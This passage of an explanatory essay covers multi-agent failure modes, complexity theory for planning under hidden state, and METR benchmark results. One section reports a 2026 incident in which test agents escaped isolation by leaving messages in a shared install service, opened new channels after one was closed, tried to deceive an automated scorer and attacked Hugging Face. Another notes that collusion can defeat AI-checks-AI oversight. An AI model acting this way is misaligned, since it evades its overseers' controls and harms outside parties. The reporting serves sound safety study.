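Barfuss and Mann's learners followed this pattern. When both observed poorly enough, mutual cooperation became stable in both games, though learners with unlucky starting policies still defected. A little noise only did harm, because the learners sometimes mistook a stag hunt for a prisoner's dilemma and defected needlessly. When only one learner observed poorly, the other exploited it.

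Shared ignorance is hard to maintain, however. In the table, each agent gains 1 point by learning to tell the games apart, whether or not the other can, but if both learn, both end up worse off than if neither had. The choice of whether to learn is therefore itself a prisoner's dilemma. Barfuss and Mann suggest that an outside authority might have to regulate what each agent can see, because competing agents are unlikely to stay ignorant voluntarily.

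These games have only two actions and very simple learners, so they show that more information can hurt a group, but not that it usually does. In the phone benchmark, the agent and customer want the same thing, so this reason for withholding information from either of them doesn't apply.

### Failures that need more than one agent

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of failure that can occur only with more than one agent. It sorts them by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, like the two cars on the narrow road. Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, as when competing sellers keep prices high.

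The mechanism that sustains cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can also sustain collusion. A seller that undercuts its rival gains at first but starts a price war, so a patient seller keeps its price up. Making agents more cooperative therefore doesn't necessarily make the result safer. Some safety schemes, for example, use one AI system to check another, and they depend on the two not cooperating.

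Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. Some of these factors can arise with a single agent and get worse with more agents. The last column of the table is an inference from Hammond and colleagues' definitions.

| Risk factor | Example | Possible with one AI agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Deception in bargaining | Yes, towards a person |
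| Network effects | An error that spreads from agent to agent | No |
| Selection pressures | Competition that favours undesirable behaviour | Yes, if developers choose between versions |
| Destabilising dynamics | Feedback loops | Yes, between an agent and its users |
| Commitment and trust | Threats and extortion | Yes, towards a person |
| Emergent agency | A goal or ability of the group that no member has | No |
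| Multi-agent security | Attacks by a swarm | No |

Two of the "yes" entries have already appeared. Krueger and colleagues' news service changed its own users, and selection among its learners made this worse.

Testing agents one at a time will miss the "no" entries. Suppose three agents vote on whether a payment is fraudulent and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If they are copies of the same model and make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, so the vote adds nothing. Testing one agent gives an error rate of 10% in both cases. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks from AI, describes such groups of agents as possibly "individually safe but collectively dangerous".

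Even when every agent does what its own user wants, agents whose users have conflicting interests will carry on the conflict, perhaps faster than the users would have. Hammond and colleagues point out that developers nevertheless build and test systems in isolation.

### The agents that were supposed to be alone

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. ExploitGym is a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Each task was specified for a single agent in its own container. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them fully from one another.

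But the containers shared a service for installing software, and agents found they could leave messages there. Within a few hours of the first message on the main board, more than 50 agents were using it. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents had joined the attack.

Many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved. According to a technical report by OpenAI, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents on the board looked for a general way to deceive the automated scorer. METR concluded that they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions.

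The agents also divided the work. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and others recruited helpers or set rules for sharing equipment. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks but would inform the rest, even though each agent's score depended only on its own task. METR found a general inclination to help "peers" in the agents' written reasoning, although recruiters also looked for agents that had little left to lose.

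OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool. It says that in rare cases agents learned to use improvised channels when the tool was off, and that training then reinforced this. An agent left a request for a missing file as early as 12 May, and an internal team saw message-board activity later that month. In late June, staff linked suspicious network activity to the agents' messages but advised that the evaluation could continue. After an outage in early July, incident-response leaders still did not recognise how important the communication was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a failure to act on several such signs, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have prompted an earlier response.

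Misclassification explains only part of this. On 8 May, before there was any message board, a single agent with an impossible task had already tried and failed to break through the same service to reach the internet. OpenAI also blames the impossible tasks and the models' persistence. It had switched off safeguards that its products use.

A lone agent's run ends when it submits an answer, so it never learns how the scorer responds. But agents on the board arranged for information from the scoring stage to reach those still running. METR judged that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. METR could not determine how much of the coordination was useful, and the agents had not found a general way past the scorer by 13 July. METR's three investigators had six days on site and relied heavily on AI tools to read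 the transcripts, so its counts are estimates.

Messages on the shared service outlasted the runs that produced them, so a new run no longer began from a clean state, and agents could observe traces of other agents' work. This made the benchmark's entries for agents, observability and episodes wrong, even though nobody had edited the benchmark. To verify a single-agent label, a designer has to check whether one run can leave something in any shared component that another run can find.

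Closing a known channel may not stop agents from communicating. OpenAI restricted the service on 5 and 6 July and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had found another way to leave messages.

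## Which property makes a problem hardest in theory?

Lost points, missed deadlines and exploited opponents are hard to compare. Complexity theory offers a common measure of difficulty, which is how fast the time or memory needed to find the best policy grows with the size of the problem's description. By this measure, chance and long horizons add fairly little difficulty as long as the agent can see the state. Hidden state adds much more, and giving several agents separate views adds even more.

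A complexity class is a set of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve within some limit on time or memory. Planning becomes a yes-or-no problem if we ask whether any policy has an expected score of at least $K$. Each class in the table contains all the classes above it.

| Class | What the hardest cases need, for a description of length $n$ |
|---|---|
| P | Time that grows like a power of $n$, such as $n^2$ |
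| NP | That much time to check a proposed solution, but perhaps far more to find one |
| PSPACE | Memory that grows like a power of $n$, with no limit on time |
| EXP | Time that grows exponentially, like $2^n$ |
| NEXP | Exponential time to check a proposed solution |
| EXPSPACE | Exponential memory |
| 2-EXP | Doubly exponential time, like $2^{2^n}$ |

A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues point out in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that nobody has proved that P, NP and PSPACE differ, although most theorists believe that P and NP do. A PSPACE-complete problem is therefore probably intractable in the worst case. An EXP-complete problem definitely is, because P and EXP are known to differ. Undecidable problems, for which no program gives the right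 answer in every case, lie beyond all these classes.

### Problems with every state listed

Suppose first that the description lists every state and every transition probability. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) establishes the complexity of single-agent problems where the state is visible or the number of steps is limited. *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999) covers POMDPs with no time limit, and Bernstein and colleagues cover problems with several agents.

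| Problem | Complexity |
|---|---|
| MDP | P-complete |
| Agent with no observations, limited steps | NP-complete |
| POMDP, limited steps | PSPACE-complete |
| Two or more agents with separate views, limited steps | NEXP-complete |
| POMDP, unlimited steps | Undecidable |

("Limited" means roughly that there are no more steps than states.)

Random outcomes add little difficulty. An MDP with random outcomes is still in P, though Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that many parallel processors can solve the deterministic version very fast, which is unlikely to be true of the random one. Long horizons also add little difficulty. According to *Solving H-horizon stationary Markov decision problems in time proportional to log H*, a program can find a nearly optimal policy for $H$ steps in time that grows only with the logarithm of $H$, so planning for a million steps takes about twice as long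 as planning for a thousand.

An agent with no sensors has an easier planning problem than one with poor sensors, because its plan is just a list of actions, whereas an agent with sensors needs a response to everything it might perceive. But the best plan without sensors is usually worse than the best plan with them. In the tiger problem, for example, an agent that can't hear should never open a door.

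### Problems with a compact description

Large problems are described by rules because they have too many states to list. A vacuum world with 100 squares has 100 positions and $2^{100}$ dirt patterns, or about $10^{32}$ states, but its rules fit on a page. Complexity is measured relative to the length of the description, so the same world looks much harder when it is described by rules than by a list of states.

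*Complexity of Planning with Partial Observability* (Rintanen, 2004) supplied the missing complexity results for problems described compactly, with the state given as a set of yes-or-no variables. There may be several possible starting states, and the planner has to find a plan that reaches the goal with probability 1. Throwing a die until it shows a six counts as such a plan, even though there is no limit on the number of throws.

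| | Deterministic actions | Nondeterministic actions |
|---|---|---|
| Full observability | PSPACE | EXP |
| No observability | EXPSPACE | EXPSPACE |
| Partial observability | EXPSPACE | 2-EXP |

Every entry in the left-hand column drops to PSPACE when actions are deterministic and there is a single known starting state, because the agent can then predict everything that will happen. Bylander proved this for ordinary planning in 1994.

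Hidden state makes planning exponentially harder because the planner must track sets of possible states. Ten binary variables give 1,024 states but $2^{1024}$ sets of states, a number with 309 digits. Nondeterminism adds less difficulty, by adding branches to the plan. Determinism still helps a little under partial observability because each possible starting state leads along only one path, so the agent's actions never increase the number of possibilities it has to consider.

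### Why hidden state is expensive

An agent with two actions and two possible observations has about $10^{12}$ possible histories after 20 steps, and it may need a different response to each. A program can search this tree of histories without much memory by keeping only the current branch, so the problem with limited steps is in PSPACE. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that an agent most likely can't even carry out an optimal policy efficiently, however much computation its designer does in advance.

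Rintanen's proof makes the difficulty more concrete. In it, a plan must reproduce a long calculation on a tape with exponentially many cells, too many for the problem's variables to record. Instead, a hidden variable specifies one cell from the start, and the plan fails if it gets that cell's contents wrong. The agent can't observe which cell it is, so a plan that is certain to succeed has to be right about all of them.

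Removing the time limit makes planning harder. *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, a survey, explains that even a finite set of states has infinitely many probability distributions over it, so a program may have to search through infinitely many plans. If the goal is to succeed with a probability above some threshold, such as 0.9, a longer plan might always do slightly better, and in general there is no way to determine when to stop searching. Rintanen's problem avoids this because certainty of success depends only on which states are possible, and there are finitely many sets of possible states.

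When later rewards count for less, a program can approximate the best score even though some exact questions about it are undecidable. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, everything after step $T$ is worth at most $10 \times 0.9^T$, which falls below 0.01 when $T = 66$. A program that looks 66 steps ahead therefore finds the best score to within 0.01. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* states that even near-optimal solutions to discounted POMDPs are undecidable, but this can't be right for an error fixed in advance, and *Finite-Memory Strategies in POMDPs with Long-Run Average Objectives* (2019) classes the approximation problem as decidable for the same reason. The exact question of whether the best score reaches $K$ remains undecidable. A program that looks further and further ahead will eventually answer it unless the best score is exactly $K$, in which case it may run forever.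 With long-run averages, there is no step after which rewards stop mattering, and even approximation is undecidable.

### Why separate views are worse

Bernstein and colleagues' result holds even if the agents share a goal and their observations together reveal the whole state. A single controller that received all of those observations would face an ordinary MDP.

Their proof uses a puzzle in which tiles have to cover an $n$-by-$n$ board so that neighbouring tiles match. For a board with about a trillion squares, $n$ takes only 20 binary digits to write. Each of two agents sees a randomly chosen square, but not the other's, and has to name the tile that belongs there. Both lose points if they name different tiles for the same square or mismatched tiles for neighbouring squares. A single agent that saw both squares could make up two tiles that fit, but two agents that can't confer need to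 agree beforehand on a tiling of the whole board.

Counting policies also shows why a second agent makes planning harder. Suppose an agent acts five times and receives one of two observations between actions. It has $1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31$ possible histories to plan for, and with two actions it has $2^{31}$, or about two billion, policies. It doesn't need to compare them all, because its best action after each history depends only on its belief. It can make the 31 choices one at a time, starting with the last step. With two agents, the best choice for one depends on what the other will do after each history the other might have had. The choices can no longer be made one at a time, and there are about $5 \times 10^{18}$ pairs of policies. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* notes that exact solutions may in practice take doubly exponential time.

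The phone-support benchmark in the previous section has this structure, although its agent and customer can talk. Communication removes the difficulty only if it is free and complete. Bernstein and colleagues mention one algorithm for agents that share all their information every $K$ steps, and the number of states it must consider grows doubly exponentially with $K$.

### Does learning follow the same order?

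These results are for a planner that already knows the rules. An agent that has to learn the rules also needs experience, which can be measured by how many attempts it takes to learn them.

A lock that opens when the agent enters the right ten digits in order can be modeled with only 21 states, one at the start and two after each digit, depending on whether every digit so far is correct. There are ten billion combinations, so if the lock gives no feedback until the last digit, the agent needs about five billion attempts on average. In general, an agent that chooses among $A$ actions at each of $H$ steps may need on the order of $A^H$ attempts, whatever learning algorithm it uses.

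If the agent can see the state, it finds out at once when a digit is wrong. It then makes at most nine failed attempts for each digit, so the lock opens by the 91st attempt.

Partial information is enough to avoid most of the search. Suppose the agent gets a signal after each digit indicating whether it is still on track, and the signal is right 85% of the time, like the growls in the tiger problem. The agent can try each digit 15 times in the first position, keep the one that gets the most on-track signals, and go on to the next position. This takes 1,500 attempts and finds the whole combination more than 90% of the time. If the signal were right only half the time, it would carry no information, and the agent would again need billions of attempts.

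More generally, a POMDP can be learned in a polynomial number of attempts if different probability distributions over the hidden states always produce noticeably different distributions of observations. Learning theorists call such problems "weakly revealing". The agent needs more attempts as the observations become less informative. A POMDP is also easier to learn if the last $m$ observations and actions identify the state, because the agent can treat each such sequence as a state. With $O$ observations and $A$ actions, there are $(OA)^m$ possible sequences, so this works only if $m$ is small.

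A long horizon adds much less difficulty if the state is visible. Zhang, Ji and Du (2020), in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?*, compared learning over many steps with the contextual bandit problem, in which each episode is a single choice. That is close to the textbook's meaning of "episodic". With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $K$ episodes, any bandit learner can fall short of the best possible total by about $\sqrt{SAK}$ in the worst case. Other researchers had conjectured that an $H$-step task would multiply the number of episodes by $H$. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm instead keeps the total shortfall to about

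$$\sqrt{SAK} + S^2A,$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. The horizon appears only inside the logarithms. To find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best, the algorithm needs about $SA/\varepsilon^2 + S^2A/\varepsilon$ episodes. With 100 states, 10 actions and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, both terms are ten million, so the sequential task takes roughly twice as many episodes as the bandit.

The comparison depends on how one counts. Zhang and colleagues cap the total reward of an episode at 1, whatever its length, so that a long task isn't harder just because it offers more reward. They count episodes rather than steps, and an episode of a thousand steps takes a thousand times as long as a single choice. The rules must also be the same at every step; otherwise, a factor of $\sqrt{H}$ returns. Perhaps most importantly, the bound grows with the number of states, $S$. An 8-by-8 Sokoban puzzle with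 over 200 trillion states would need impractically many episodes under this bound, and real tasks tend to gain states as they get longer.

### Converting one property into another

The properties are not as separate as the tables suggest, because a designer can often trade one for another.

| Property | What it can become | Cost of the conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | A visible belief state | A finite list of states becomes a continuum |
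| Chance | A hidden random seed | Part of the state is now hidden |
| Unknown rules | A hidden part of the state that never changes | The designer needs a list of possible rules |
| Other agents | Part of the transition probabilities | The others' policies must stay fixed, or be part of the state |
| Delayed actions | A list of pending actions in the state | The number of states multiplies |

Planning with belief states, as in the tiger problem, is the most familiar conversion. To remove chance, imagine that someone draws all the random numbers before the task starts and keeps them secret. If a command works 95% of the time, draw a number $u$ between 0 and 1 for each step and let the command work whenever $u$ is below 0.95. The next state is then

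$$s_{t+1} = g(s_t, a_t, u_t),$$

where $g$ involves no chance at all. Backgammon becomes deterministic in this way if a sealed envelope already holds every roll of the dice, and the players couldn't tell the difference. But a planner that treated the result as just another deterministic problem with hidden state would have moved from EXP to EXPSPACE in Rintanen's table. It would have thrown away the useful fact that no earlier observation reveals anything about the next roll.

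Ng and Jordan (2000) used this conversion in *PEGASUS*, a method of searching for good policies in a simulator. It tests every candidate policy on the same random numbers, so none scores higher because of better luck. Suppose one command works when $u$ is below 0.95 and another when it is below 0.90. Estimating the difference between their success rates with independent trials requires averaging out the luck of both. With shared numbers, the results differ only when $u$ falls between 0.90 and 0.95, so the same precision takes about a third as many trials.

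Unknown rules become hidden state if the designer adds a variable for which set of rules is in force. With three possible sets of rules, the eight-state vacuum world becomes a 24-state POMDP. The agent then needs a probability for each set, and often nobody can justify one. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that lacks those probabilities and must do as well as it can in the worst of $n$ possible models. For a limited number of steps, the problem remains PSPACE-complete, so lacking the probabilities does not put it in a harder complexity class.

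Uncertainty about which model is correct does change the form of the best policy, which may need to choose actions at random. Brice and colleagues give an example with two possible models and four actions, *a* to *d*. The best action is *b* in one model and *a* in the other. Tossing a coin between *a* and *b* guarantees an expected score of 0.5, but tossing a coin between *c* and *d* guarantees 0.75, although neither is the best action in either model. With $n$ possible models, a mixture of at most $n$ deterministic policies is always enough. Brice and colleagues also use an earlier proof that uncertainty about the rules, the rewards or the starting state can be rewritten as uncertainty about either of the other two. On this view, an unknown performance measure is another form of hidden state, though the textbook's fourth edition treats it as a sign of a multi-agent task.

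One agent's transition probabilities can include the behavior of the other agents, as in the formula for learning against a learner. This is exact if the other agents' policies are fixed and depend only on the current state. If they remember or learn, the state has to include their memories, which the first agent usually can't see. When all the agents work for the same designer, they can be treated as one agent that chooses everybody's actions. Ten agents with five actions each then become one agent with nearly ten million actions. The conversion also assumes that the agents share everything they see, and Bernstein and colleagues take their result as strong evidence that no efficient conversion to a single-agent POMDP exists without such sharing.

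Delay is the easiest property to convert. An agent whose actions take effect ten steps later can add the ten pending actions to the state. If the agent has four possible actions at each step, this multiplies the number of states by about a million.

### Do the properties belong to the world?

Backgammon with fresh dice rolls and backgammon with rolls fixed in advance in a sealed envelope are the same environment under Van Roy's definition, because the players' observations have the same probabilities in both. Whether a problem is "deterministic" or "fully observable" therefore depends partly on how someone writes it down.

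Such a difference in description can become a real one, though, if the agent has an action that reveals it. Some video games store the random seed when the player saves, so reloading produces the same dice rolls, while others draw new numbers after each reload. A player who never reloads can't tell the two kinds of game apart, but one who does can learn the next roll in the first kind and avoid a losing move.

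An exact conversion leaves the best attainable score unchanged, because the agent has the same choices and the same information when it makes them. These choices and this information seem to be the best candidates for properties of the task itself. Complexity classes depend more on the description. Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues (1997), in *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems*, found that the complexity of these problems ranges from logarithmic to exponential space, depending on the type of policy and how the description represents the process.

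Even which of two agents counts as more intelligent can depend on the formal framework. In *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander and Pedersen study how to convert agents from one framework to another without changing their ranking. They give a sufficient condition for one measure of intelligence, but show that the condition is sometimes impossible to meet.

### Grading an environment by its simplest optimal agent

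In 1993, Littman proposed classifying an environment by the simplest agent that is optimal in it, in particular by how much that agent must remember and how far ahead it must look. This avoids arguments about whether a dice roll is random or was fixed in advance and hidden from the agent, since the optimal behaviour is the same either way.

Here is how the scheme would grade some examples from earlier sections. Foresight is the number of rewards, including the immediate one, that the agent must consider.

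| Environment | Memory | Foresight |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting separate parts | None | 1 step |
| Vacuum world, free moves | None | 2 steps |
| Vacuum world, 1 point per move | Whether it has visited the other square | 4 steps |
| Switching to a higher income | None | 3 steps |
| Repeated tiger problem | The current lead, while it is below 2 | 1 step |

In the vacuum world with a move penalty, checking the other square loses 1 point at once and has an even chance of gaining 1 point at every step from the second onwards. On average, the agent breaks even over three steps and comes out ahead over four, so it has to look ahead to see that checking is worthwhile. In the tiger problem, the agent has to remember the growls but doesn't need to look ahead. Listening loses 1 point, which is better on average than opening a door until the agent has heard two more growls from one door than from the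 other. That is also the best time to open a door in the long run.

The textbook classes both the tiger problem and the penalised vacuum world as partially observable and sequential, although only one of them needs foresight. Littman's grades better indicate how much memory and planning a designer needs to build in.

The scheme's weakness is that a problem must be solved before it can be graded. It also gives too much weight to perfection. In the penalised vacuum world, an agent with no memory got about 98% of the attainable score by occasionally moving at random. An environment may require an enormous memory for the last 2% of the score and none for the rest.

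In *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021) analyse a version of Q-learning that summarizes its history in a limited number of internal states and can run in an environment of any complexity. The time it takes to approach its long-run performance depends on the number of internal states and on how long it takes to evaluate the best policy the agent can represent, but not on the complexity of the environment. The agent's eventual loss per step is at most a constant times the distortion, which measures how much the agent loses track of by treating different histories as the same.

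This guarantee helps an agent in a world it could never model in full, but it is only as good as the summary. A vacuum agent without memory can't tell whether the other square is clean or dirty, yet the value of moving differs by hundreds of points between the two cases. The distortion is then so large that the guarantee is almost useless, even though the random agent does well. A designer still has to find a good summary, because the theorem doesn't provide one.

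### What worst-case results leave out

A complexity class describes how quickly the hardest problems in a family get harder as they get larger, and most of the examples here are easy problems from hard families. A person with a pocket calculator can solve the tiger problem, even though it belongs to a family that is undecidable without a time limit. The proofs rely on environments with a long computation or a trillion-square puzzle hidden inside them, and there is no reason to expect a refinery to contain either.

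Settling for a less than optimal policy doesn't remove the worst case. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that finding a good policy is NP-complete even when the agent may use only one fixed rule for each observation. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can even approximate the value of the best such policy. In practice, structure that the general problem lacks can help, such as observations that reveal a lot or agents that rarely interfere with one another. For example, Brice and colleagues' practical algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case, but it was much faster than the only earlier exact method on standard test problems.

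The classes also can't separate tasks that share the same labels. Medical diagnosis and refinery control are both POMDPs, so the same theoretical results apply to both. Those results give designers a reason not to look for an efficient method that solves every POMDP exactly, but they don't show which of the two problems is harder.

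## Do the dimensions predict how well present agents perform?

Benchmark results come from particular agents doing particular tasks, so they test the dimensions more practically than complexity classes do. If the dimensions predict performance, agents should do worse on tasks with, for example, a changing environment or irreversible mistakes than on other tasks of the same length. The comparison has to hold length fixed because longer tasks give agents more chances to fail.

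### METR's messiness factors

Kwa, West and colleagues at METR came close to running this test in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They had noticed that agents struggled in "messier" environments, where feedback was unclear or the agent had to search for information, so they listed 16 factors that might make real work harder than benchmark tasks. Two contractors and a researcher marked each factor as present or absent in the tasks of two collections, HCAST and RE-Bench. HCAST's software tasks take people from a minute to 30 hours, and RE-Bench's machine-learning problems take about eight hours. A task's messiness score is the number of factors present.

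Eleven of the factors correspond at least loosely to the textbook's properties. The grouping below is an inference from the definitions.

| Textbook property | Messiness factors |
|---|---|
| Dynamic | The environment changes even if the agent does nothing; the task needs real-time coordination |
| Multi-agent | Other agents or programs exploit weak behaviour |
| Sequential | A limited resource can run out; the agent can't easily restore the starting state; an irreversible mistake is fairly likely |
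| Partially observable | The agent must seek information; it can't easily tell which effects are its own; it has no ready way to check its answer |
| Unknown | The situation is novel; the scoring rules are partly hidden |
| None | The task comes from real life; scoring is not purely automatic; the result must serve an unstated purpose; the agent must modify itself or its tools; the agent must improve its general ability |

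The definitions are quite specific. For example, a task counts as having irreversible mistakes if a fairly weak practitioner would have more than a 20% chance of permanently lowering the achievable score during the first half of the work. This definition lets a rater judge reversibility, which the textbook leaves out. No factor distinguishes discrete from continuous tasks, and chance is included only where it makes effects hard to attribute.

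The average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that "write a good research paper" would score between 9 and 15. To separate the effect of messiness from that of length, they predicted each task's success rate from its length and compared the prediction with the actual rate. On the HCAST tasks, each additional messiness factor lowered success by about 8.1%, and messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that length did not.

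The paper defines the gap between actual and predicted success in two ways, as a plain difference and as a share of the prediction. If a task's length predicts 50% success, two more factors would lower that to about 34% under the first definition and 42% under the second, a substantial effect in either case.

However, agents did not improve more slowly on messier tasks. On tasks of less than an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the cleaner half.

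The score adds one point for each factor, whether an opponent or a spending limit, so it doesn't show which factors lower performance. It would also be hard to find out from these tasks, since most had static environments, very few penalized a single mistake, and none involved other autonomous agents, though five required code that could withstand an adversary. Kwa and colleagues add that they chose factors they expected to trouble the models of the time, so the measured effect may be too large, and may be smaller for later models.

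Nobody seems to have repeated the scoring with 2026 models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's web page of current measurements, still cites the 2025 result. It also cites follow-up work in which agents did much worse when METR judged their work as a whole than when it relied on an automatic test. How work is scored relates to one of the five factors that have no counterpart in the textbook.

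One small experiment shows how hard it is to isolate a factor. Kwa and colleagues took a task that asks for a fact from a folder of documents, gave the files and folders meaningless names, and made the prompt vaguer. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, improved from 34% to 50%. The original prompt had mentioned the "AR report", while the document used the name "ARA report", and o1 often searched for the exact phrase, found nothing and guessed. The vaguer prompt removed this misleading clue, and o1 searched more widely.

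### The time a skilled person needs

A simpler predictor ignores all 16 factors and uses only the time that a skilled person takes. METR fits this curve to each model's results:

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big).$$

$p$ is the probability of success, and $t$ is the time a human takes to do the task, usually the geometric mean over several people's successful attempts. As before, $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The parameters $h$ and $\beta$ are fitted separately for each model. When $t = h$, the model has a 50% chance of success, so $h$ is called its 50% time horizon. The horizon measures task difficulty in human time, not how long the model can work. The slope $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If a model succeeds on 80% of tasks a fifth as long as its horizon, the curve predicts that it will succeed on 20% of tasks five times as long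 as its horizon.

Tasks of every length affect a model's estimated horizon. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours, yet METR put its horizon at 59 minutes. The model had solved none of the tasks that take two to four hours, which lowered the fitted curve.

The time a task takes humans predicts agents' success well on METR's tasks. In the 2025 data, the logarithm of that time explained about 80% of the variation in average success. This figure isn't directly comparable to the one for messiness, which came from a narrower set of tasks and covered only the variation that length had not explained. Messier tasks also tend to be longer, so length captures part of the effect of messiness. If a changing environment slows people down as much as it hinders agents, the analysis attributes the difficulty to length.

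By 2026, METR had few tasks that were still hard for the best models. Its collection had grown to 228 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the collection nearly saturated. According to *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 94% of the tasks that take between 16 minutes and 1.1 hours, so its results on the 82 shortest tasks added almost no information about its horizon. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

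METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows that the data leave even a shorter horizon uncertain. In March, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 11 hours 59 minutes. Excluding public tasks reduced it to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model had done very well on a few RE-Bench problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop only shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

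Better results on short tasks can shorten the estimated horizon. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9. With no failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve fell more steeply and so crossed 50% earlier.

The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. The times also depend on who does the work. On problems from METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers, and the models' results fitted the contractors' times better. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small and biased sample of people.

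Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. This curve predicted held-out results better than the best of METR's versions. It was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that in this range, tasks that took people longer were hardly any harder for AI systems. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

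### What human time leaves unexplained

GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that, of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 solved about a third every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest. Something besides length must separate the tasks it always solved from those it always failed.

The same pattern appears across the whole collection. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if length alone determined the chance of success, a model's repeated attempts at a task would all have the same outcome in about 60% of cases. The actual figure was 83%. Kwa and colleagues also found that different models tended to do unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.38. Something besides length therefore makes some tasks harder than others, but it could as easily be their subject matter as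 anything in the textbook's list.

Tests of agents that operate ordinary computer programs give a clearer sign that the textbook's properties matter. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), agents struggled with 76.3% of the tasks that people had rated hard, 57.4% of those rated medium and 44.4% of those rated easy. Some of the easy tasks require closing a moving pop-up window or checking by eye that an edit has worked. People do this easily, but the agents saw only occasional screenshots. A moving pop-up is harder for an agent that gets one picture every few seconds than for a person watching the screen, so dynamism and observability depend here on the agent's sensors, as one would expect from PEAS. The number of steps the agents took was related to the time people needed, but their success was less closely related to it.

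Human time is also a weaker guide in some other fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite low correlations between human time and success for video understanding and for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) compared older and newer models on labour-market tasks, using workers' evaluations. Performance improved by similar amounts in most job families, but the change could vary even among tasks of similar duration, possibly because the tasks had different structures. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

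### Environments generated for comparison

*AutoEnv* (2025) describes a way to generate environments that could be made to vary one property at a time, which existing benchmarks were not built to do. It separates an environment into the rules for what happens next, the rules for what the agent observes, and the rewards, so an experimenter could in principle hide part of the state without changing anything else. Generating an environment cost $4.12 on average. The collection has 36 environments with 358 levels, on which seven language models earned between 12% and 49% of the normalized reward.

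*AutoEnv* also tests eight ways for an agent to learn from experience. Each method selects a candidate version of some part of the agent, tries to improve it and evaluates the result. No single method worked well across the collection, and each method's gain shrank quickly as the number of environments grew.

This supports part of the textbook's claim, that a design that suits one environment may not suit another. The textbook also claims that a few named properties predict which design will suit, and an average over 36 varied environments can't establish that. A more informative experiment would compare pairs of environments that differ only in what the agent observes, or only in when it receives rewards, and see whether the best method changes.

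### The effective horizon

An older line of work in reinforcement learning started from the algorithms instead of a list of properties. Many of them begin by acting more or less at random. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, asked how far ahead such a learner has to plan if it judges each plan by following it and then acting at random. Let $m_k$ be the number of random continuations it needs per plan to identify the best next action when it plans $k$ steps ahead, and let $A$ be the number of available actions. The effective horizon is the smallest value of

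$$k + \log_A m_k.$$

The ten-digit lock from the previous section has a long effective horizon if only opening it earns a reward. After the right first digit, random entries open the lock once in a billion tries, so $m_1$ is about $10^9$ and the effective horizon is about $1 + 9 = 10$. If every correct digit earned a reward, one try per digit would be enough, and the effective horizon would be 1.

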